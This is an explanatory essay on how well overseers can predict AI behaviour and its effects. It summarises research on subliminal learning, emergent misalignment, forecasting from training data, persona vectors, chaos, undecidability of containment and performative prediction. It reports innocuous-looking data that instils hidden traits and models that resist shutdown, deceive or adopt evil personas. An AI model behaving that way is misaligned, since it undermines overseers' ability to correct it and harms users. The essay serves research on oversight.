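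A reader can see that insecure code is flawed, but in subliminal learning, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues described later in 2025, a reader can't see anything wrong with the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies without telling it about the animal, and asked it for its favourite animal. In one series with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

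The information seems to lie in slight statistical differences between the numbers a wolf-loving model picks and those it would otherwise pick. Earlier researchers, cited by Nief and colleagues, removed the effect by excluding from training the places where teacher and student would have chosen differently. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, directions in a network's internal activity that bring out a trait. A student that learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers also learns the direction that shaped them.

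Changes to the training setup or the prompt can weaken or remove the effect. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The strength of the effect depended on the size of the add-on, and the best size was different for cats and eagles. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in half its answers did so in only 12.9% when the experimenters removed the system prompt it had trained with. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

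The effect may therefore pose little risk to a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, though the evidence comes from small models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through an OpenAI service whose method is not public.

### Old bird names and a dictator's tastes

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues published examples of models generalising oddly from fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Betley's colleague Owain Evans for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in mid-2026, explains that the data in another experiment listed harmless preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer, and that the model identified as Hitler after training. According to the introduction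 to the interview, this data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

Whether a human overseer could spot the pattern in the training data depends on how they audit it. Checking one line at a time would find nothing, but someone who read all the lines together and asked whose tastes they described might well recognise the man. The results are also easy to explain afterwards, since old bird names appear in old books. It was much harder to predict which of several possible lessons the model would learn from the data. For example, it could have learned only to use old names for birds.

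Training data sometimes affects behaviour the way most people would guess. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, and extra text about good behaviour cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference but did not remove it.

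### Can anyone forecast the effect from the data?

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how often people would wrongly predict a model's behaviour from its training data, which a few striking cases can't show. They built an automatic search for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that cause a small model to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search produced 6,575 such datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

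Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick, from the list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers about 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

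GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did better, with 86% on the lenient count and 57% on the strict one. The lenient score is inflated because when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored about as well as the researchers on that count, or slightly better. The strict count is the fairer comparison, and the model did far better than the researchers on it.

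These results don't give an error rate for ordinary training data, because the search selected datasets partly for being hard to predict. The effects were often modest, but most carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues tried five others, the largest of which was eight times the size of the original, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. Among the datasets whose effects no automatic forecaster predicted, 53% did. This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code consistently affects only very large models, but different behaviours may depend on size in different ways.

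Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a more practical test. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure such as deception or flattery, a forecaster states the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure noticeably more common. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. They measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

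Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the problem. They combined four numbers in a simple statistical model:

- how often this type of failure had appeared in other training runs
- how coherently the data pushes towards it, as judged by an AI that searches the dataset
- how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any type
- how often the model already shows the failure before fine-tuning

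This forecaster scored 0.80 on datasets and models it had not seen. All of these models were stronger than the ones it had learned from. Its average squared error was 0.134, a moderate improvement on the error of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78) from always forecasting 22%, the share of cases in which a failure appeared. Nearly all the weight fell on the third number. An overseer would learn from it that a dataset is bad in general, but would learn less about which failure to expect.

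The benchmark's harmful datasets contain examples of bad behaviour that a careful reader could find, though they are subtle enough to get past an automatic monitor. A dataset with no bad behaviour in it, such as the bird names, would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chats, the resulting models chose fewer bad answers on those questions but behaved little better in open conversation. Developers can also save time with tools that predict how well a model will learn its task, but *TuneAhead* (2026), which presents one, warns against using it as a safety filter.

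### Forecasts from inside the network

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Some traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used such directions, which they called persona vectors, to score training data before training a model on it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this method, which has four steps.

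1. Run the model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, and subtract the average activations. The difference is a vector *v* for the trait.
2. Take a training example with request *x* and answer *y*, and have the model, as it stands, write its own answer *y′* to the same request.
3. Record the activations *a* for both answers and compute *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)].
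4. Average the result over the dataset.

A high score means the training answers lie further towards the trait than the answers the model would already give. The subtraction in step 3 matters because training on an example that matches what the model already does will barely change the model.

Kowal and colleagues checked scores of this kind by retraining. They mixed harmless examples with an equal number of flawed ones, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and removed the examples with the highest scores. Models fine-tuned on the remainder were substantially less evil, as judged by another model, and models fine-tuned on only the highest-scoring examples were more evil. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the persona-vector score and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, an older method that uses the network's gradients to estimate what would happen if one example counted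 slightly more. Kowal and colleagues also showed mathematically that the persona-vector score is a simplified version of an influence calculation, which helps explain why it works. The full influence calculation, aimed at a trait instead of a single answer, performed best.

These experiments are good evidence that the scores rank the examples within a dataset sensibly, but weaker evidence that an overseer could forecast how far a new dataset will shift a model. The overseer also has to name a trait before computing its vector, and would be unlikely to think of checking for nineteenth-century behaviour before fine-tuning a model on bird names.

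Li and colleagues instead forecast which questions will bring out the misalignment after fine-tuning. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from their average on the training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. There was almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each network. Both choices make the correlation look stronger than it would be for a single question, although many other layers gave a similar result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning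 could predict a model's later alignment scores in some detail.

Researchers disagree about what changes in the network. Some think the model takes on a villainous persona learned from its original training text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this view by tracing the relevant features to stories about villains and domination in a public text collection. It reports that adjusting such features reduced misaligned answers to as little as 1%. Li and colleagues object that different datasets push the network in different directions. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 out of 1, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had almost none (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned. When they rewrote advice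 as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the effect shrank by about half on average. If they are right, an overseer who relies on a single vector for "evil" will miss some of the datasets they would want to catch.

An interpretability tool that finds a quirk researchers trained into a model may fail to find one that arose by itself. Researchers usually test these tools on models they have trained to have a hidden quirk, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that the results depend heavily on how they trained it in. With one such model, a different procedure for generating the training data made the quirk consistently harder to find.

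*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts behaviour one answer at a time. Before the model produces the first word, the method predicts the answer's activations and uses them to predict whether the answer will involve, for example, deception. It did better than predicting from the request alone in all four groups of behaviour, though some of the gains were small. Such a forecast might help block a bad answer, but it comes too late to inform decisions about training.

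Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this without special tools. That may not last, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Results like these don't fit Remmelt's claim that interpretability cannot help in principle. At present, though, interpretability is a modest forecasting tool. It can rank training examples and indicate where a known problem will show up, but none of these studies used it to predict a type of behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

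### What past behaviour bounds

An overseer can also watch what a model does and extrapolate. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly how far such extrapolation can go. They assume the AI picks whichever action it expects to score best, according to an internal model of the world. This internal model is a mathematical description that reproduces the AI's choices, and they make no claim about how the AI actually works. They also assume that the AI's expectations are correct in its training environment, a property they call grounding.

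Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, here a tablet and an injection. In training, 40% of the patients have normal blood pressure. Half of these recover with the tablet, and all recover with the injection. Across all patients, 40% recover with the tablet and 60% with the injection, so the AI gives the injection. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to normal. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

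The records don't show whether the injection is the better choice, although it appears to be. The other 60% of patients had abnormal blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they fare once a drug has corrected it. They may differ from the rest in fitness or in some other unrecorded way. With the injection, the overall recovery rate after the change could range from 40%, if none of them recover, to 100%, if they all do. For the tablet, the same reasoning gives 20% to 80%. The two ranges overlap, and Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match the training records exactly but make different predictions about the new patients.

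| | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in training | 40% | 60% |
| Recovery after the change, by one internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery after the change, by another internal model | 80% | 40% |
| Range that the records allow | 20–80% | 40–100% |

The general rule compares the worst case for one action with the best case for another. Write *P*(*z*) for the share of training patients who had the blood pressure *z* that everybody will have after the change, and *R*(*d*) for the share who had it and recovered with treatment *d*. If the AI has no other information about a patient, the overseer can rule out treatment *d\** exactly when some other treatment *d* satisfies

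*R*(*d*) > *R*(*d\**) + 1 − *P*(*z*).

In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so the overseer cannot rule out the tablet. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever the inequality fails, two internal models exist that fit every observation but favour different actions, so better analysis of the same records would not help.

Prediction is easier if the new situation was already common in training. With the same recovery rates, the inequality holds once more than two-thirds of the training patients have normal blood pressure, and the overseer can then be sure that the AI won't choose the tablet. Records from several environments narrow the ranges further. But if the overseer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

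The result also depends on the AI pursuing what the overseer measures. Suppose it instead pursues a stand-in for recovery that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover. In the original example, the AI could estimate the injection to be at most 40 percentage points worse than the tablet. With the stand-in, that limit rises to 64 points, and without any known link between the stand-in and recovery, there is no guarantee. Language models may not fit the assumptions well, since it isn't obvious that a model trained on old bird names is maximising anything. But the prediction depends on these assumptions, so an overseer who drops them can predict less.

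This limit applies to an overseer who only watches the AI. An overseer who could read the AI's internal model would know which row of the table applied, and Bellot and colleagues hope their result will encourage work on reading such models. The hospital could also test the AI on cases in which patients take the second drug, and see what it picks.

### Surprising when found, or unpredictable in principle

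Whether a result is surprising depends on what people expected at the time. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it, but Li and colleagues predicted where it would appear using activations that could have been measured before the fine-tuning began. Published surprises are also a biased sample, because few people write papers about fine-tuning that went as expected.

Some of the remaining uncertainty is due to chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that can decide whether an effect appears. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned in one training run but not in the other. When Ye and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning, some datasets lost their effect. In subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues found that which numbers the teacher model happened to generate mattered much more than randomness in the student's training,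 so two files of numbers that look equally meaningless can have different effects. A forecaster can still give sensible probabilities, but cannot say what a particular run will do.

Calling a behaviour unpredictable in principle is a stronger claim, and it requires an argument that the overseer lacks the necessary information. Bellot and colleagues make such an argument about an overseer who has only records of past behaviour and must predict behaviour in a changed environment. Their argument doesn't extend to a developer who has the training data, the starting parameters and the random choices, because together these determine the trained model. The developer can find out how that model behaves by training and testing it.

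As with the preference for library A, though, someone first has to think of the right test. Ye and colleagues observe that nothing marks data with surprising side effects as risky, and that there are too many possible effects to check. But the researchers in their study described most of their answers as educated guesses, and their confidence tracked their accuracy. An overseer who can tell that a forecast is weak can test for longer, or release the model to fewer people at first.

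## Predicting the effects of behaviour in the world

Suppose that, after testing, the overseer knows what a model will output for any request, so *f* is no longer a problem. The effect, *e* = *g*(*y*, *w*), still depends on the state of the world, *w*, and on how the world responds. An overseer never knows *w* exactly, and small errors in estimating it may grow. Even someone who knew *w* exactly might need as long to work out the consequences as they take to happen, or might face a question that no general method can answer. People also react to a model's outputs, which changes the world that its later outputs affect.

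### Small errors that grow

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across chaos while repeating a computer simulation of the weather. In a recollection quoted in Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, he says he typed in rounded numbers from an earlier printout. The new run matched the old one at first, but then the differences doubled about every four simulated days, and by sometime in the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other.

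Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same instability in three equations for a fluid heated from below. He also reduced it to a rule that can be worked by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result is more than 1, subtracts that result from 2. Starting from 0.31, it gives 0.62, 0.76, 0.48, 0.96 and 0.08. Starting from 0.311, it gives 0.622, 0.756, 0.488, 0.976 and 0.048. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, from 0.001 at the start to 0.032 after five steps.

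In general, if an initial error δ₀ grows at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it is about δ₀e^(λ*t*). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but this extends the horizon slowly because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀. Measuring a thousand times more finely adds ln(1000)/λ to the horizon, which is the time the error takes to double about ten times (2¹⁰ is 1,024). With Lorenz's rule, an error of 0.001 grows to about a half in nine steps, and an error of 0.000001 takes 19. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported doubling times of two to four days in the large computer weather models of the period, so the same improvement would add between three and six weeks.

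Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some systems, possibly including the atmosphere, cannot be predicted beyond a certain time, however small the initial errors are. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger scales. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives a scaling argument for this limit. With the distribution of energy that Lorenz used, each halving of scale multiplies the time an error takes to spread to the next scale up by about 0.63. The total time for an error to spread from infinitely small eddies is then 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …, or about 2.7, times the length of the last and longest step. Eliminating errors at ever smaller scales therefore extends the forecast by less and less. Lorenz's model gave horizons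 of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* says that meteorologists widely accept the theory but are less happy with the model behind it, whose equations describe a two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large scales, rather than errors that have grown from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful forecasts out to at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional limit, using starting conditions adjusted by machine learning. These were hindcasts, forecasts of weather that had already happened, so they show that good enough starting conditions exist but don't show that a forecaster could find them before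 the weather happens.

A forecaster can sometimes do better by ignoring detail. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why AI weather models are so accurate. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days, though the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error. They also trained a model on a simpler artificial system, where they could control exactly what the training data contained. When the model had seen only the large, slow variables, its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the full system. They think such models learn how small scales affect large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small-scale errors. They also mention an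 old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current models train on about 40 years.

Applying the horizon formula to an AI model's effects requires evidence that errors grow exponentially and an estimate of how fast. Remmelt appealed to chaos theory without providing either. The rate matters a great deal. If the error in a forecast of library A's market share doubled every year, an overseer who knew today's share to within one percentage point could still forecast it to within 16 points four years ahead, leaving enough time to notice a problem and act.

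### Weather and climate

Lorenz observed in 1963 that the statistics of a turbulent flow are often regular even though its details are not. His 1975 paper builds on this to distinguish weather, the state of the atmosphere at one moment, from climate, the statistics of its states over a long period. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day a century ahead, but it still makes sense to ask how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change average temperatures. Lorenz separated such questions, which compare two sets of conditions, from questions about what will happen at a particular time.

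Many of an overseer's questions are also comparisons, such as how many more firms will depend on library A if coding assistants pick it 60% of the time instead of 50%. The overseer doesn't need to know which firms those will be to answer this. If 10,000 firms choose independently, each with a 60% chance of picking A, the share that picks A will typically differ from 60% by only about half a percentage point.

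But firms that use the same assistant may not choose independently, because a new version that favours a different option would change many firms' choices at once. If any two firms' choices have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the share cannot fall much below √(ρ × 0.24), however many firms there are. With ρ = 0.1, that is about 15 percentage points. So a large number of users makes the share predictable only if the developer can also predict whatever shifts their choices together, which here is the next version's behaviour.

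Lorenz added that only some systems, which he called transitive, settle into a single set of long-run statistics. Others have two or more possible climates, and chance may decide which one they end up in. A market in which popular libraries attract more users could be like this. If either A or B will eventually attract nearly all the users, an average of the two outcomes describes neither. Still other systems have statistics that hold steady for a long time and then change, and some scientists had suggested that ice ages come about this way. In such a system, a few quiet years of records would be little help in predicting the long run.

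Forecasts of averages also depend on a model that still holds when conditions change. Lorenz warned that a formula that fits past observations can fail outside their range, and noted that all standard weather observations come from a period between ice ages. Similarly, most records of how software libraries spread come from human programmers who were not all taking suggestions from the same few AI models.

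An overseer can use an average only if the harm shows up in it, as it does in the number of firms that will depend on A in three years. The overseer can't use an average to predict when somebody will find the flaw, but doesn't need the date to know that many firms would be exposed.

### Steering without a long forecast

A controller can also keep a chaotic system near a chosen state without forecasting far ahead. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do this with small adjustments. A simplified version of their method works on Lorenz's doubling rule, which leaves the number 2/3 unchanged. If a value is slightly away from 2/3, its distance from 2/3 doubles at every step. The controller waits until the value comes close to 2/3, measures how far off it is, and applies a nudge that should cancel the next doubling.

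If the measurement is accurate to 0.001, each nudge leaves the value off by only twice the measurement error. The value then stays within 0.002 of 2/3 indefinitely, and no nudge is larger than 0.006. Without the nudges, an error of 0.001 would make a forecast useless in nine steps.

The time between corrections must be well within *T* in the earlier formula. If the controller can measure and correct only at every fifth step, the value strays by up to 0.032. At every ninth step, it strays by about 0.5, and control is lost. The corrections must also be large enough. If they are limited to 0.006, the controller can do nothing until the value happens to come within about 0.003 of 2/3, which takes around 330 steps on average.

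A developer is well placed to steer an assistant's preference for library A in this way, because it can count the assistant's choices in its logs every day and can retrain the model or add a rule. The effects of that preference are much harder to steer. Firms have already installed A, the developer cannot remove it from their software, and nobody can measure an undiscovered flaw. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) want AI engineers to borrow from control theory, but they note that control systems can exert influence while AI systems are mostly exposed to their environment.

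Steering also requires that the controller can recognise its target and undo its mistakes. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's controller can miss and try again because the system will eventually return close to the target. An overseer can't correct an effect that destroys something irreplaceable, and so needs to forecast it.

### Systems with no shortcut

Chaos limits forecasters who cannot measure the present precisely enough. But a system can be hard to predict even for someone who knows its exact state. Scientists call a system computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its future state, so finding out what it will do after a million steps requires working through them all or doing a calculation about as long. This is the idea behind the earlier comparison between an AGI and an ecosystem.

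Lorenz's doubling rule is chaotic but not irreducible, because anyone with the exact starting number can skip the steps in between. A formula he derived implies that the value after *n* steps is the distance from 2ⁿ times the starting number to the nearest even number. Starting from 0.31, after five steps, 2⁵ × 0.31 is 9.92, which is 0.08 away from 10, as before.

By contrast, a player of the Game of Life knows the rules and the starting pattern exactly, but has no general shortcut for predicting what a pattern will eventually do. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. People have built working computers out of its patterns, so a general shortcut for predicting them would also work for computer programs, and no such shortcut exists.

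A forecaster can still predict an irreducible process by running its steps faster than the real system does. Lorenz mentioned in 1975 that the large weather models ran at most about a hundred times faster than the weather, and forecasters still found them useful. A developer can likewise run a copy of an AI model in a test environment before releasing it. Predicting the model's effects is harder, because nobody can run a copy of the world. A simulation has to leave most of the world out, and the choice of what to leave out limits how accurate its forecast can be.

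Irreducibility also concerns the full state of a system, and a forecaster may want to know much less. A person doesn't need to follow a sorting program's comparisons to predict that it will put a list in order. The earlier forecast that AlphaZero would win at chess is similar, and such forecasts can be quantified with players' ratings, which are calculated only from the results of past games. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 91% for a gap of 400 points.

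Such a forecast depends on knowing the program's goal, since an equally strong program trained to lose would use the same skill to get the opposite result. It also requires a record of the program's results against comparable opponents. To forecast an AI system's effects this way, an overseer would need to know the system's goal and have evidence that it could overcome the obstacles it would face. Past behaviour may fit more than one goal, so watching the system might not be enough to identify its goal.

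Even a correct forecast of this kind covers only the system's goal. An overseer might predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict how many pawns will be left on the board. Similarly, training that rewards a coding assistant for accepted suggestions will probably produce an assistant whose suggestions programmers accept, and an overseer could forecast that with some confidence. But if thousands of firms ended up using the same library as a result, that would be a side effect the forecast didn't cover.

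### What no checker can decide

Some writers on AI safety base a stronger claim about prediction on mathematical theorems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

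No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a harmful command. Suppose one could. Take an arbitrary program *P*, and write a new program that first runs *P* sealed off from the outside and then sends the harmful command. The new program sends the command if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether *P* finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible in general.

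Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* describes how Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI in 2021. They consider an AI that can run any program, in a world that may contain any input, and suppose that its code includes an operation named HarmHumans(). Deciding whether the AI will ever carry out that operation is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes. They conclude that no containment procedure can guarantee safety under all conditions.

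The conclusion is correct, but it applies to a procedure that has to work for every program and doesn't rule out a proof about a single program. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that engineers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls such a program fully controllable. He concentrates on self-improving superintelligence because he considers it the hardest case, and a solution to it would also work for the easier ones. That is a good reason to study it, but failure in the hardest case doesn't show whether the easier ones are solvable.

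Turing's proof doesn't cover a language model that answers a single request, because the model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of a word and always finishes if the developer caps the length of the answer. In principle, someone could try every possible request, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces and requests 100 pieces long, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ of them, far too many for any computer. A proof about the model's behaviour would therefore have to use some structure in the model that makes it unnecessary to try every request. An agent that writes and runs its own programs, with no limit on time or memory, comes closer to the case that Turing's proof covers.

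Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to check. For example, a developer who wants to be certain that an assistant installs only approved libraries can send every installation command through a short filter that rejects any other library. The developer then has to verify only the filter, not billions of parameters. Engineers can also use a checker that may answer "don't know". Such a checker can be right whenever it calls a program safe, as long as people are willing to reject the safe programs it cannot settle. Haider argues that perfect containment is impossible, but still recommends monitoring and imperfect checks with a small error rate.

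The larger problem with the argument from undecidability, for an overseer, is that it depends on harm being an operation in the program. In the library example, no line of code corresponds to HarmHumans(), because suggesting A is harmless in itself. An assistant that provably never installs an unapproved library could still lead thousands of firms to the same approved one. An overseer with a perfect checker for outputs would still have to work out *g*.

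### When people respond to the model

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but many predictions do change what they are about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and they write *D*(θ) for the data that arises when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then the average error on that data:

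PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on one case. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the people they are about.

Developers usually deal with this by retraining on new data, releasing the result, and repeating. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced would give the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

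Suppose the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, towards 0.25, where the forecast and the actual probability of heads are both 75%. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the model forecasts 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. This forecast is further from the actual probability, yet it scores better because it makes the coin land heads more often, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If the model forecast people's behaviour instead, a developer who selected models by their score after release would favour models that made people more predictable.

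Retraining doesn't always converge. If the outcome is 1 whenever the model forecasts less than a half, and 0 otherwise, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Drivers produce a similar pattern when they all take the road an app has recommended as clear. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in θ, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For stronger responses, they construct cases in which retraining never converges. The error functions of large neural networks generally lack the curvature the theorem requires, so it applies to them only as an analogy.

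Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong influence. He considers a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Part of the watch time, *s*, reflects the video's quality, and part is *b* times the prediction itself. A penalty *r* on large predictions gives the update

next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + *r*).

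Without the penalty, a *b* of 3 would triple any discrepancy each round. With *r* = 6, each round shrinks the discrepancy to three-sevenths of its size, and the predictions settle at *s*/4. They are too low, but they still rank the videos by quality. If the influence is stronger for some videos than for others, the ranking can be wrong.

Hardt's result also lets the developer measure feedback without knowing why people respond as they do. In his model, each change in the predictions is *b*/(1 + *r*) times the previous change, so three successive versions are enough to calculate *b*. This works only if nothing else, such as people's tastes or how they respond, changes between versions.

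The same arithmetic applies to an assistant whose code becomes training text for its successor. If each round of training adds a ten-point preference for library A, and a fraction *b* of the previous version's excess preference returns through the training text, the excess settles at 10/(1 − *b*) points. For *b* = 0.3 that is about 14 points, not much more than the original ten. For *b* = 0.8 it is 50 points, which would take A from half of all choices to all of them. The importance of the loop therefore depends largely on *b*, which a developer could try to estimate. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that generative models trained partly on their own output also settle down, provided that output makes up a small enough share of the training data.

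Perdomo and colleagues assume that releasing the same model at two different times would lead to the same response. In practice, the response can change because users learn and competitors release their own products. Hardt shows that when responses change over time, retraining still erases the first model's influence if the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty, but it may never settle at one point. Where it does settle, the model's predictions fit the world it has helped to create. People may not want that world, even if it is stable. For example, it could be a market in which every firm uses library A.

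## How a small error can cause a large harm

An overseer who can't forecast every effect of a model can't assume that small errors will have small effects. Chaos can amplify an error, but so can several more ordinary mechanisms. A model may repeat a rare error many times, or all its copies may make the same error at once. Training may push the model toward behavior that the overseer scores too highly. Systems that receive a faulty output may spread the fault faster than anyone can stop it.

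### One in a billion, a billion times

Suppose each of a model's actions has a probability *p* of causing some serious failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a billion and the model takes a billion actions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The chance of exactly one is 37%, and the chance of more than one is 26%. After three billion actions, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. A popular model can take that many actions quickly. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day.

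Ordinary testing almost certainly won't find a failure this rare. A developer who tests 10,000 actions has one chance in 100,000 of seeing it. If *n* tests all pass, the statistical rule of three puts the true failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a model with a failure rate of 3/*n* would pass all *n* tests only about 5% of the time. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion actions.

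To support a claim of one failure in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. At one test a second, these would take 95 years on one machine or three and a half days on 10,000 machines. If a person must spend a minute judging each result, the judging would take about 25,000 working years.

Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and the checker recognises a failure. Testers can do better by writing requests designed to cause failures. If these requests are a thousand times more likely than ordinary ones to trigger the failure, 10,000 of them are about as likely to reveal it as ten million ordinary tests. But nobody knows how much more likely they are to trigger a failure that hasn't been seen before.

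Repetition doesn't make each failure larger. If the one failure in a billion loses somebody an afternoon's work, that is the total harm. The 63% chance of at least one failure is alarming only if a single failure can do great damage.

### Copies that fail together

The formula above assumes independent failures, but copies of one model don't fail independently. In the library example, suppose there are 10,000 firms, and each library has a 1% chance per year that somebody finds a serious flaw in it. If the firms divide evenly among 100 libraries, there is a 63% chance each year that a flaw exposes some of them, but usually only 100 or 200. The chance that flaws expose 1,000 or more firms in one year is below one in ten million. If all the firms use library A, there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw exposes all 10,000.

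Both arrangements expose 100 firms a year on average. Sharing a library makes incidents rarer and much larger, which is worse if harm grows faster than the number of firms involved. Harm may well grow faster, because 10,000 firms that need help at once compete for the same few specialists, and an attacker can reuse one method on all of them. But a popular library also has more people looking for its flaws, and one repair fixes a flaw for every firm. The assistant in the example also raised A's share only from 50% to 60%, so a flaw would expose 6,000 firms instead of 5,000.

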